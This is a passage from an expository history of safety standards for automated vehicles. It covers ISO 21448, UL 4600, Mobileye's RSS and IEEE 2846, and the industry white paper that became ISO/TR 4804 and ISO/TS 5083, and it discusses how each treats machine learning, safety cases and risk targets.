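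The calculation doesn't cover attackers, because it applies to conditions that occur by chance and attackers search for the rare inputs that make the system fail. ISO excludes security from both editions and leaves it to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The 2019 text covers a street painting of a running child, which is meant to slow human drivers and could also fool a camera, but a sticker designed to make a network misread a stop sign is left to security engineers. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a pedestrian braking system, leaves out security because SOTIF does.

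ISO's suggested tests for sensors and algorithms include adding noise and randomly altering patches of an image. These tests are useful for checking how a system handles dirt, glare and electrical interference. They are of little use for checking how it handles adversarial examples, because random changes rarely match those designed to fool a network.

### Two pages on machine learning in 2019

The 2019 document mentions machine learning in its introduction, as one way a function may fail to understand a situation. The detailed advice is in a two-page informative annex, Annex G, "Implications for off-line training". It describes a process in which developers collect data from test tracks, simulation and public roads, label the objects in it, and check the labels. They then train the model and test it on the training data against limits on false alarms and missed objects.

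The annex warns that this last test may not be enough, because the model may have learned coincidental features of its training data. It suggests testing again on a database that the team has collected and labelled separately. For data collection and labelling, it recommends a form of failure analysis that engineers already use on manufacturing processes. The team asks how bias could enter at each step, for instance through too few routes, vehicles or kinds of driver. The annex also suggests treating parts of the training process as software tools, which ISO 26262 already requires engineers to check if their errors could reach the product.

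Most of this was elementary to machine learning researchers. They had routinely tested on separate data for decades, and the annex sets neither a minimum test size nor an acceptable error rate. The annex was more useful to safety engineers because it connected an unfamiliar process to methods they knew.

The annex cites only one work, Koopman and Wagner's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, once on bias in the collected data and once on coincidental features. The whole document's bibliography has eleven numbered entries. Both of Koopman and Wagner's points count as guidance on the scale of uptake.

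*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) showed how the general method could also cover distribution shift. It classed inputs unlike the training data as unknown hazardous scenarios, and inputs from outside the operational design domain as known hazardous ones. This classification is only approximate, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on one that closely resembles its training data.

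### What the 2022 edition added

The committee circulated an enquiry draft for the usual twelve-week vote, from 20 January to 14 April 2021, and ISO published the standard in June 2022. It has 181 pages, compared with 54 in its predecessor. A table in the introduction now explicitly assigns the "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to this standard.

The new definitions also help to classify a learned system's mistakes. A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. Omitting an uncommon road sign from the specification is an example of the first, while a camera that cannot resolve a specified sign at the required distance has a performance insufficiency. Spanfelner's group had doubted that anyone could write a complete specification for perception, and the standard now treats gaps in the specification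 as something to look for and manage. The two kinds of insufficiency are harder to separate in a neural network because the training data serve as much of its specification.

Annex D.2 succeeds Annex G. Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) lists it under the title "Implications for Machine Learning". It is part of a 20-page informative annex that also covers subjects such as communication between vehicles. The bibliography has grown to 57 entries. Six consecutive entries concern machine learning and, judging by their position, support Annex D.2. Koopman and Wagner's paper is still among them.

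Two of the five new entries deal with uncertainty. Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) distinguishes uncertainty caused by noisy input, such as a blurred figure in fog, from uncertainty caused by too little training data. A car could slow down when either is high. The other entry is a 2019 workshop paper by Phan, Khan, Salay and Czarnecki. Salay and Czarnecki had also analysed ISO 26262. The 2019 document already included an instruction for designers to consider wrong outputs that a system reports with high confidence, but it cited no research on measuring that confidence.

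The remaining three works cover ways of finding out what a network has learned. They are a book by Molnar on explaining opaque models, a survey of visual methods by Zhang and Zhu, and a paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The paper describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. A high test score will not reveal this problem if the test photographs carry the same tag.

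| Finding or problem | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn coincidental features | Guidance | At least cited |
| Estimating a model's uncertainty | No research cited | At least cited |
| Explaining what a model has learned | Absent | At least cited |
| Adversarial attacks | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Conditions change after release | No clause on operation | Field monitoring required |

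The entries marked "at least cited" could be guidance but not requirements, because Annex D is informative. The strongest change was Clause 13, which is new and does not single out machine learning. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises it as requiring a process for monitoring cars in use, for example to check whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. This monitoring is the standard's main defence against distribution shift, since a team cannot test before release for changes nobody has foreseen.

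### Criticism and the next edition

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that the standard relies on the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. Two teams could both report a clean test while counting different events as failures. The 2022 text partly addresses this, because a team's acceptance criterion may include physical limits that mark when behaviour becomes hazardous, such as the 340 milliseconds of needless braking. But each project chooses its own limits, so results remain hard to compare.

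Others want the standard to include firm numbers. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. ISO holds that targets depend on the market and the conditions of use, and a parking aid and a driverless taxi clearly need different ones. This is a good reason not to set one failure rate for all products, but a weaker reason to leave the confidence level open, since a committee could set a minimum confidence level for all products without fixing their failure rates.

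*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 21448 keeps the definition of risk from ISO 26262, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. This definition leaves out who bears the harm. One principle the 2019 text offers for setting targets is "globally at least as good", which allows a new system to increase one risk if it reduces others enough. A car that protected its occupants better but endangered cyclists more could pass. Another principle in the text, reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, would at least require the carmaker to consider the cost of protecting cyclists.

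ISO has withdrawn the 2019 document and lists the 2022 edition as due for revision. According to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the revision began on 14 October 2025 and ISO's functional safety working group is responsible for it. The Serbian standards body's entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists the project as reaching the working draft stage on 3 July 2026. The scope in that entry repeats the 2022 wording, which excludes cybersecurity threats.

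## UL 4600 and the safety case, 2018 to 2023

While ISO's committee was extending its SOTIF document to driverless cars, the researchers Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner were drafting a separate standard for them in the United States. They had already argued that test driving alone could not validate a car with learned components. Their company, Edge Case Research, worked with UL on the standard, UL 4600, which covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It sets rules for the safety case, the written argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but does not include a test that the vehicle must pass.

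### From a talk to a published standard

According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of a talk Wagner gave at a UL event on 26 April 2018. Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, then began discussing a standard with him. A month before the talk, a self-driving test car from Uber had struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. The article gives no link between the crash and the project other than their timing.

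The finished standard would not have covered the Tempe car, which was a prototype being tested under human supervision. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) outlined a separate safety case for such tests. It warned that supervisors can find it harder to keep a test safe as the automation improves. The crash may have influenced UL 4600 more through Uber. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) traces Uber's internal safety guideline to the company's review after an accident. Uber published a safety case framework in July 2019, and its head of safety, Nat Beuse, was among the first to join the panel that voted on UL 4600.

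UL had a draft by March 2019, while it was still recruiting that panel. It released a version for review in October and finished the voting text by 13 December. That text, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), is nearly identical to the first edition, so the panel must have had most of its influence before the final vote. UL published the first edition on 1 April 2020, just over a year after the first draft and just under two years after Wagner's talk.

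The panel's 31 members approved the document after UL had received hundreds of comments. The members came from organizations including Argo AI, Aurora, Uber, Intel, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation, several universities and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was not a member when Prince described the panel in *UL 4600*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast recorded before the third edition. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that he was the document's primary author.

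### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a claim states a property of the system, an argument gives the reasons for believing the claim, and evidence such as test results supports the argument. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) uses the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians, with the argument that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. This is too much to establish in one step, so the developer divides it into smaller claims that each need their own evidence: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it manoeuvres around those it has detected, and it stops if it cannot manoeuvre.

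UL 4600 requires the whole safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that this definition comes from a British defence standard. The case covers the vehicle and everything else its safety depends on, which may include roadside equipment and maintenance.

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre tread on a freshly paved black road. UL grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. On the scale of uptake, a research finding behind a mandatory or required prompt has become a requirement, and a finding behind a highly recommended or recommended prompt has become guidance. But a prompt generally obliges a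 developer to address a topic, not to achieve a particular result. The standard runs to 281 pages, and developers may leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle.

UL 4600 also lets developers choose their development process. The first edition of Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a hazard log but accepts any reasonable method of finding hazards. Developers do not have to follow the V process of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, although they can use conformity with those standards as part of their safety argument.

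Experts from the development team make a technical assessment of the finished safety case. An independent assessor then audits it, mainly for completeness and traceability. The drafters originally planned for external assessment, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the independent assessor can come from inside the company. Prince gave the director of the engineering department that built the system as an example of someone too close to the work. Koopman recommends an outside firm. A developer who conforms to the standard gets no special certificate and does not have to publish the safety case.

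### Safety performance indicators

Even a careful safety case may rest on an assumption that proves wrong in traffic. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators, which it defines broadly as performance metrics related to safety. Koopman, crediting discussions with the engineer Aaron Kane, proposed a stricter definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). It defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement does not meet the threshold, the claim is false and the developer must find out why.

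How smoothly a vehicle corners is worth measuring for passengers' comfort, but it is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% miss rate becomes an indicator only when the developer states how low the rate has to be, given what the other sensors catch. Some indicators give early warning, such as the number of pedestrians one sensor misses. Others count harm, such as collisions, or track the quality of work, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs.

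Many indicators are meaningful only for a whole fleet. Koopman gives the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not disprove the claim, because it may be the one the case allowed for. At exactly the permitted rate, a fleet would have two or more incidents in its first 100 million kilometres about 26% of the time, so two would be weak evidence of a problem. Five or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

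### What UL 4600 asks of machine learning

Sections 8.3 to 8.5 of UL 4600 cover sensing, perception and machine learning. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the voting draft, a developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report at least the rate of false negatives (real objects the system missed) and the rate of false positives (objects it reported that were not there). Both are common measures in computer vision research. UL 4600 made them a requirement, though it sets no maximum for either, while the 2019 SOTIF document's advice on training was only informative.

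A low average miss rate can hide a group of people whom the detector always misses. Prince recalled Koopman's example of a detector that was more than 90% accurate on some test data but missed everything yellow, the color road workers in Pennsylvania wear. UL lists known pitfalls in the standard so that developers can learn from one another's mistakes, and its long lists of unusual conditions serve a similar purpose. Working through these conditions gives developers a reason to check whether their training and test data include such cases, although UL does not say how many examples are enough.

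The connection between UL 4600 and published research is looser on robustness. UL (2021) told NIST, the US standards institute, that learned systems can change their behaviour in ways their designers do not expect. It gave Eykholt and colleagues' experiment with patches on a stop sign as an example, but did not connect the experiment with a particular prompt in the standard. UL also recommended considering hard limits that stop a learned system from acting harmfully near the edge of its operational design domain.

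UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition, requires a security plan but excludes most other details of information security. It covers foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, which goes further than ISO 21448. The scope gives damage to a sensor as an example of a physical attack, so engineers could disagree about whether patches on a stop sign count as one.

Changing a model affects the whole safety argument because it makes earlier test results out of date. UL expects the safety case to cover the product's entire life, so a developer who retrains a detector needs to review the claims that depend on it. An alert from an indicator may prompt the retraining. Edge Case Research (2020) included training data among the root causes that engineers might have to fix after such an alert.

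Research reached UL 4600 most directly through Koopman and Wagner, who wrote the draft. In 2016 they had raised the problem of missing requirements and suggested deploying in stages. Four years later, UL 4600 allowed developers to argue for safety without a complete specification and called for them to keep checking the argument in use. Developers who want a more detailed procedure for the learned component can use AMLAS, a separate method.

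### A safety case for one claim

In a hypothetical example, a company's fleet of driverless taxis uses the pedestrian detector that made no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images. The taxis also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The table shows a safety case for one claim about the detector, with invented figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On lit city streets, the camera detector misses at most 3 in 10,000 pedestrians within 30 metres |
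| Argument | It found every pedestrian in the test images, and those images are representative of the people the taxis will meet |
| Evidence | The test results, a check of the labels, and a comparison of the images with a survey of the streets |
| Indicator | The number of pedestrians within 30 metres whom the lidar tracks and the camera misses, counted across the fleet each week |
| Threshold | 45 misses per 100,000 pedestrians |

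At the claimed limit, the camera would miss 30 of every 100,000 pedestrians on average. The company sets the threshold at 45 misses a week because weekly counts vary by chance. If the fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians a week and the true rate is exactly at the limit, the count will exceed 45 in fewer than one week in a hundred.

Suppose the count is 60 one week, and the engineers find from the recordings that 40 of the people missed were using wheelchairs. The test results were accurate, but the argument was wrong because the survey of the streets had not counted wheelchair users and the test images contained almost none. The lidar detected all 60 people, so the taxis may still have avoided everyone, in which case the indicator exposed the mistake before anyone was hurt.

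The company could limit where the taxis drive while it collects new images and retrains the detector. It would then need fresh test images. It should also look for other groups that the survey missed.

This indicator also leaves out some failures, because the count does not change when the camera and the lidar both miss a person. Koopman's suggested indicators include the rate at which several sensors fail together and how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian. To measure either, the company needs another record of where people were, such as a later review of the recordings.

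### The missing pass mark

Underwriters Laboratories (2020) acknowledged on publication that UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a survey, described the lack of road-test benchmarks and safety criteria as the standard's limitation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that, under the standard's definitions, a vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so whoever writes the case also decides what "safe" means. The standard's highly recommended prompts include adding up the risks of the whole system, but UL sets no limit on the total.

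Prince defended this approach as the only practical one. Companies were using different technologies in different conditions, and she doubted that the committee could have agreed on fixed requirements even in five years. Koopman also rejects a single number as the measure of safety. He and Widen argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria. A vehicle that causes less harm than human drivers overall might still shift risk onto vulnerable people, or drive in a way that would be negligent if a person did it.

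This is a good argument for having several pass marks instead of one, but not for having none. UL could have required, for example, that a driverless fleet pose no more risk to pedestrians than human drivers do, without fixing an overall level of risk. UL calls the requirements of the third edition "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposed another way to decide when a vehicle is ready, by combining testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. A conscientious company could use it to decide whether to wait, but without a rule for how much of each is enough, a regulator would find it hard to refuse a permit.

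### An argument written to persuade

People who write safety cases usually work for a company that wants to put its product on the road, and under UL's definition the case must be compelling. They may select favourable evidence or narrow a claim until it is easy to support. In the taxi example, they could narrow "pedestrians" to people on foot without saying so, and the evidence about wheelchairs would then no longer count against the claim.

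UL's prompts make this harder because they raise doubts that the author did not choose. A consumer representative on the panel also valued the duty to explain the design in terms other people can understand, but those people may all work for the same company. The independent assessor mostly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while colleagues of the people who built the vehicle judge whether the case's technical reasoning is sound. A complete and well-organised argument could therefore pass with a serious mistake in it. Outsiders may have no chance to find it, because the company can keep the case private, along with whether it conforms to the standard. After the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room."

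Safety performance indicators are a stronger answer to the objection, because the number of missed pedestrians does not depend on how well anyone wrote the argument. But the company chooses the thresholds and must act when a measurement fails one. Some failures will appear during testing, but the rarest will probably appear only after release, when the public is already exposed to them.

### Later editions and adoption

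Some critics thought 2020 was too early for a standard and feared that it would lock in outdated technology. Koopman replied that UL 4600 does not require any particular technology and that UL would update it every year or two. The second edition, published on 15 March 2022, revised the requirements for safety cases, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking, and added a requirement that occupants be able to get out safely on demand. The summary of changes in Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) does not single out machine learning.

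The third edition followed in March 2023 and added trucks, including groups of trucks that drive together. UL had begun a separate trucking standard, but the panel did not find the differences from cars large enough to justify one, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. The new edition also has more on what happens after a crash, such as how emergency workers can safely handle a damaged vehicle. It is still the current edition, so updates have come less often than Koopman expected.

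Companies have mostly used UL 4600 as a guide. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo called it "a suggested standard" and noted that it prescribes no overall design process. According to UL Standards & Engagement, Waymo and Aurora have since referred to UL 4600 in documents about their safety cases. These references show that the standard has influenced how companies present their arguments, but they are weaker evidence of conformity than an independent assessment would be.

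UL 4600 remains voluntary in the United States, where UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* reports no mandatory federal regulations specifically for autonomous vehicles. Koopman (May 2025) proposed adapting UL 4600 into a regulatory standard. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) reported that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard and that Japan's National Institute of Informatics was studying it.

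Governments have also written their own rules. On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted regulations that require audited safety management and continuous monitoring from January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UL 4600 has similar provisions, but this does not establish that the UN took them from UL. In August 2026 China issued a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported.

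## Company papers that became standards, 2017 to 2025

Koopman and Wagner came to UL 4600 from university research and their own small company, but two other documents on driverless cars began in large firms. In 2017 Mobileye, Intel's driver assistance company, published a mathematical model of safe driving that became the starting point for the IEEE 2846 standard. In 2019 eleven companies published a white paper that ISO developed into a technical report and later a technical specification. Mobileye's model does not cover mistakes by machine learning components, which the white paper discusses in an appendix.

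### A model of careful driving

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) doubted, as Kalra and Paddock had, that test driving could show a driverless car to be safe. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and assumed that the public would accept only a thousandth of that rate from machines. Demonstrating such a rate would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the driving would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They did not trust simulation to replace the driving either, because a simulator that correctly predicts the accidents of one version of the software may still miss an odd manoeuvre in the next version that confuses human drivers.

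Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of rules for the software that decides how to drive. It does not promise that a car will never crash, since a car with neighbours on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The aim is that the car never causes a crash. RSS has five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
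- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The Mobileye team derived the RSS rules from the duty of care in negligence law, which requires drivers to take reasonable care. A driver who prepared for the worst that every other road user could physically do would be unable to drive in traffic. Drivers therefore make assumptions about what others will reasonably do, and RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers.

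### The safe following distance

For two cars in the same lane, the smallest safe gap d is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. After responding, it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

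Two cars, one behind the other, are travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. Mobileye's team left the response time and the acceleration and braking limits to regulators, so the values here are only illustrative. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second before it responds, then needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the gap must be at least 79 metres.

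| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe gap at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 135 m |

The last row covers the case where the car ahead could stop instantly. Planning for that case would be very safe but would slow heavy traffic to a crawl. Whoever chooses the values decides how to balance safety against the flow of traffic.

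When the gap falls below the safe distance d, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because d allows for the worst case, the cars cannot collide between one safe moment and the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended this by induction to the whole journey. With several cars nearby, the software calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest.

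The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car in the example brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that follows RSS exactly but does no more than it requires will hit the front car at about 25 km/h.

Other researchers examined the model's mathematics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had written the model as equations of motion but had not put its rules into formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. It supplied a logic of obligations and permissions to make this possible. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following the model do not collide longitudinally (along the lane). Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, valued RSS for breaking safety down into conditions engineers can check, but asked what a full safety proof would need.

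### Perception outside the proof

The formula treats the speeds and the gap as known. If a neural network fails to detect the car ahead, the planner has no gap to check and may hit the car without breaking any rule it can apply. The proof therefore does not cover the man with the surfboard or a stop sign with stickers.

Mobileye's team dealt with sensing errors separately. They proposed that at least two independent subsystems detect every object, and estimated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. The figure is plausible if the subsystems are independent. For both to fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, each can fail at most about once in 32,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. But Szegedy and colleagues had already found that networks share some of their mistakes,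 and fog can blind two cameras at once. If one failure in a hundred affected both subsystems, they would fail together about once in three million hours, some 300 times the target rate.

The team had called the statistical approach to safety "naive at best", yet their own method relies on statistics for perception. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, concluded that nobody can yet expect formal proofs for complex learned systems and that evidence from data is unavoidable. The two positions are compatible if the proof covers only the driving rules and data provide the evidence for perception. They conflict when a single network handles both perception and planning, because there is then no separate planner to apply the rules to.

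### From RSS to IEEE 2846

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also publishes standards. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported that Jack Weast, an Intel executive in charge of vehicle standards at Mobileye, would lead a new IEEE working group and that Intel would offer RSS as a starting point. The group first met on 30 January 2020, according to IEEE's *working group materials*.

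The group soon turned to the assumptions behind the model. A presentation from that July, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), lists safety metrics and raises the question of what they measure. One metric divides the actual distance to another vehicle by the minimum safe distance, so a score below 1 means the gap is too short. With the values in the table above, a 70-metre gap scores 0.88 if the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and 1.16 if it can brake at only 6 m/s². Because the assumed braking rate determines whether the same gap counts as safe, companies that choose their own assumptions cannot compare their results.

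Five task forces wrote the first draft. According to IEEE's *July – December 2020 Status Report* (2021), the group reviewed several models besides RSS, including Rulebooks and Nvidia's Safety Force Field. It listed features the models shared but noted that the list might be different for machine learning models. The group hoped to publish the standard by the end of 2021, and IEEE published it in April 2022.

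| Element of RSS | Treatment in IEEE 2846-2022 |
|---|---|
| Limits on what other road users will reasonably do | Kept: developers "shall" consider a minimum set of assumptions |
| A single model for all driverless cars | Generalised to any safety-related model |
| Safe-distance formula and required response | Dropped from the normative part, which covers only the assumptions |
| Values for braking, response time and so on | Left open, as in RSS |
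| Proof that the car never causes a crash | Dropped: IEEE gives no guarantee of overall safety |
| Errors in perception | Out of scope |

The scope on IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page also excludes errors in predicting what other road users will do. On the scale of uptake, Mobileye's central idea became a fairly weak requirement, because a developer has to consider how hard the car ahead might brake but can then choose a figure that allows a short gap. IEEE 3321-2024, a later recommended practice, offers methods for finding suitable values. IEEE (2024) also described an amendment with more scenarios and kinds of road user, which it has since approved as 2846a-2025.

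### Eleven companies and one white paper

Work on the other document began in autumn 2018. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) summarised how to design and test cars that drive themselves under set conditions, with or without a driver ready to take over. Its authors worked for Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen, and included Weast, who later chaired the IEEE working group. The paper involved 60 specialists and ran to 157 pages, according to a slide presentation with the same title (2019). The companies published the white paper on 2 July 2019 and applied to ISO for a technical report on 4 September.

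Appendix B deals with deep neural networks, and it is far more detailed than the two pages in the SOTIF document of the same year. It covers only networks trained on labelled data, and it excludes end-to-end systems, which Salay and colleagues had also advised against. The appendix divides development into four steps:

1. **Define.** The team states where the car will drive, what the network must detect and how to measure its performance. The measures should include robustness to adversarial attacks, which ISO 21448 leaves to security engineers.
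2. **Specify.** The team describes the data and the labels. It decides, for example, whether someone on a Segway is a "person" or a "cyclist", because inconsistent labels make the network less safe.
3. **Develop and evaluate.** The team trains the network and tests it on data kept out of training, before integrating it into the rest of the driving system.
4. **Deploy and monitor.** The team watches for inputs and conditions that differ from the training data, including distribution shift.

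Each step produces documents for the safety case, such as a report on label quality. The appendix also describes software that runs alongside the network to catch its mistakes. One kind checks whether an object's position and speed are plausible, and another checks whether the input resembles the training data. The companies cite Koopman and Wagner for a backup that keeps the car within safe limits.

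The companies recommend a uniformly distributed dataset, with rare conditions as well represented as common ones, which helps a team find out whether the detector fails in snow. But a miss rate averaged over such a dataset does not measure the miss rate in ordinary traffic, where snow may be rare, so the team has to reweight the results before comparing them with a safety target. The companies set no target and leave the required detection rate as a question for the developer. They describe the appendix as potential solutions that research may make outdated.

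### From white paper to ISO specification

ISO published the technical report *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* as ISO/TR 4804 on 3 December 2020. Its introduction opens with almost the same sentences as the companies' white paper, although neither the introduction nor the foreword mentions that paper. Its annex on neural networks has the same title as the white paper's appendix.

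In May 2022 ISO marked the report for revision. Simkin expected the successor by the end of 2023, but ISO published it on 28 April 2025 and withdrew the report the next day. The successor, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025), is a technical specification and contains requirements. Its working group included firms beyond the original eleven. For example, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA led the British delegation, according to its *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*.

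| | White paper, 2019 | ISO/TR 4804, 2020 | ISO/TS 5083, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the advice on AI | Appendix B | Annex B | Annex B |
| Subject | Deep neural networks | Deep neural networks | Artificial intelligence |
| Status of that advice | Possible solutions | Informative | Informative |
| Requirements elsewhere in the document | None | None | Yes |

Six years after the white paper, the advice on AI covered a broader subject but was still not binding. To claim conformity with the specification, a manufacturer must meet its requirements on design, validation and operation, but does not have to follow the annex on AI.

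The companies' main safety goal, a "positive risk balance", also became less central. It meant causing fewer crashes than the average human driver. In 2020, ISO added avoiding unreasonable risk to this goal. The 2025 specification requires developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a quantitative risk balance is only one of its example solutions. This change makes sense because human drivers' accident records differ between countries and kinds of road, but it also gives developers more room to choose a standard their cars can meet.

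### Was the company route faster?

The white paper became an ISO document very quickly, but the other steps took much longer.

| Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, July 2019 | ISO/TR 4804, no requirements | 1 year 5 months |
| White paper, July 2019 | ISO/TS 5083, with requirements | 5 years 10 months |
| RSS paper, August 2017 | IEEE 2846, with requirements | 4 years 8 months |
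| Koopman and Wagner's paper, 2016 | UL 4600, with requirements | About 4 years |

UL 4600, which originated at a university, led to requirements sooner than either company paper. The comparison is rough, because Koopman and Wagner also ran a company and UL's procedure differs from ISO's. Still, it suggests that the white paper advanced quickly mainly because a technical report needs less agreement and is not binding.

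University researchers without a sponsor found it harder to get their work into standards. Salay and colleagues at Waterloo published detailed proposals for ISO 26262 in 2017, but the 2018 edition kept its old approach to software. The eleven companies could apply for an ISO project two months after publishing and had the staff to complete it.

### Arguments for and against company authors

Engineers who build these systems know about problems that outsiders may miss. For example, the white paper's list of labelling errors includes splitting a partly hidden object into several. An annotator might label a pedestrian behind a lamp post as two people. The companies also had links to research. Jelena Frtunikj, who co-wrote the white paper, had also co-written Frtunikj and Fürst (2019), *Engineering Safe Machine Learning for Automated Driving Systems*, for a safety conference five months earlier.

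A company whose paper becomes a standard may set terms its own products already meet. Mobileye's paper presents the RSS rules together with a design for a car that complies with them, so a standard that required RSS would have suited Mobileye well. The normative part of the standard does not require Mobileye's formula, which supports Weast's reply that the standard favours no technology. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that about 30 organisations took part with one vote each, and RSS was one of several inputs. Weast stepped down after publication, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair, according to IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022).

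But a vote among competitors tends to remove anything that one of them would find difficult. Weast called the standard "a minimum bar and baseline" and said the group had to give up the idea of perfect safety, because a perfectly safe car could hardly move. That is a good reason to accept some risk, but it does not explain why the standard should leave every value open. The white paper had a similar limit. In a presentation for Continental, Lanyi and Syguda (2019) described its content as a minimum basis shared by the partners and said a real product would always need further measures.

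ISO/TS 5083 also exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it appeared. The exemption is practical because a company cannot easily change how it developed a car, but it benefits established manufacturers, including any that helped write the text.

In 2024, before the specification appeared, Ullrich and colleagues criticised car safety standards more broadly. They found that these standards paid less attention than general AI standards to data and to the whole life of a system. The eleven companies had covered both subjects in 2019, so lack of knowledge does not explain the gap. The companies had presented their advice as provisional, which was reasonable when the methods were new. By 2025 some of it, such as keeping test data separate and writing down what each label means, was settled enough to require. ISO was by then covering AI in cars separately in ISO/PAS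 8800, which may be why the annex remained informative.

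## ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the specification that follows it

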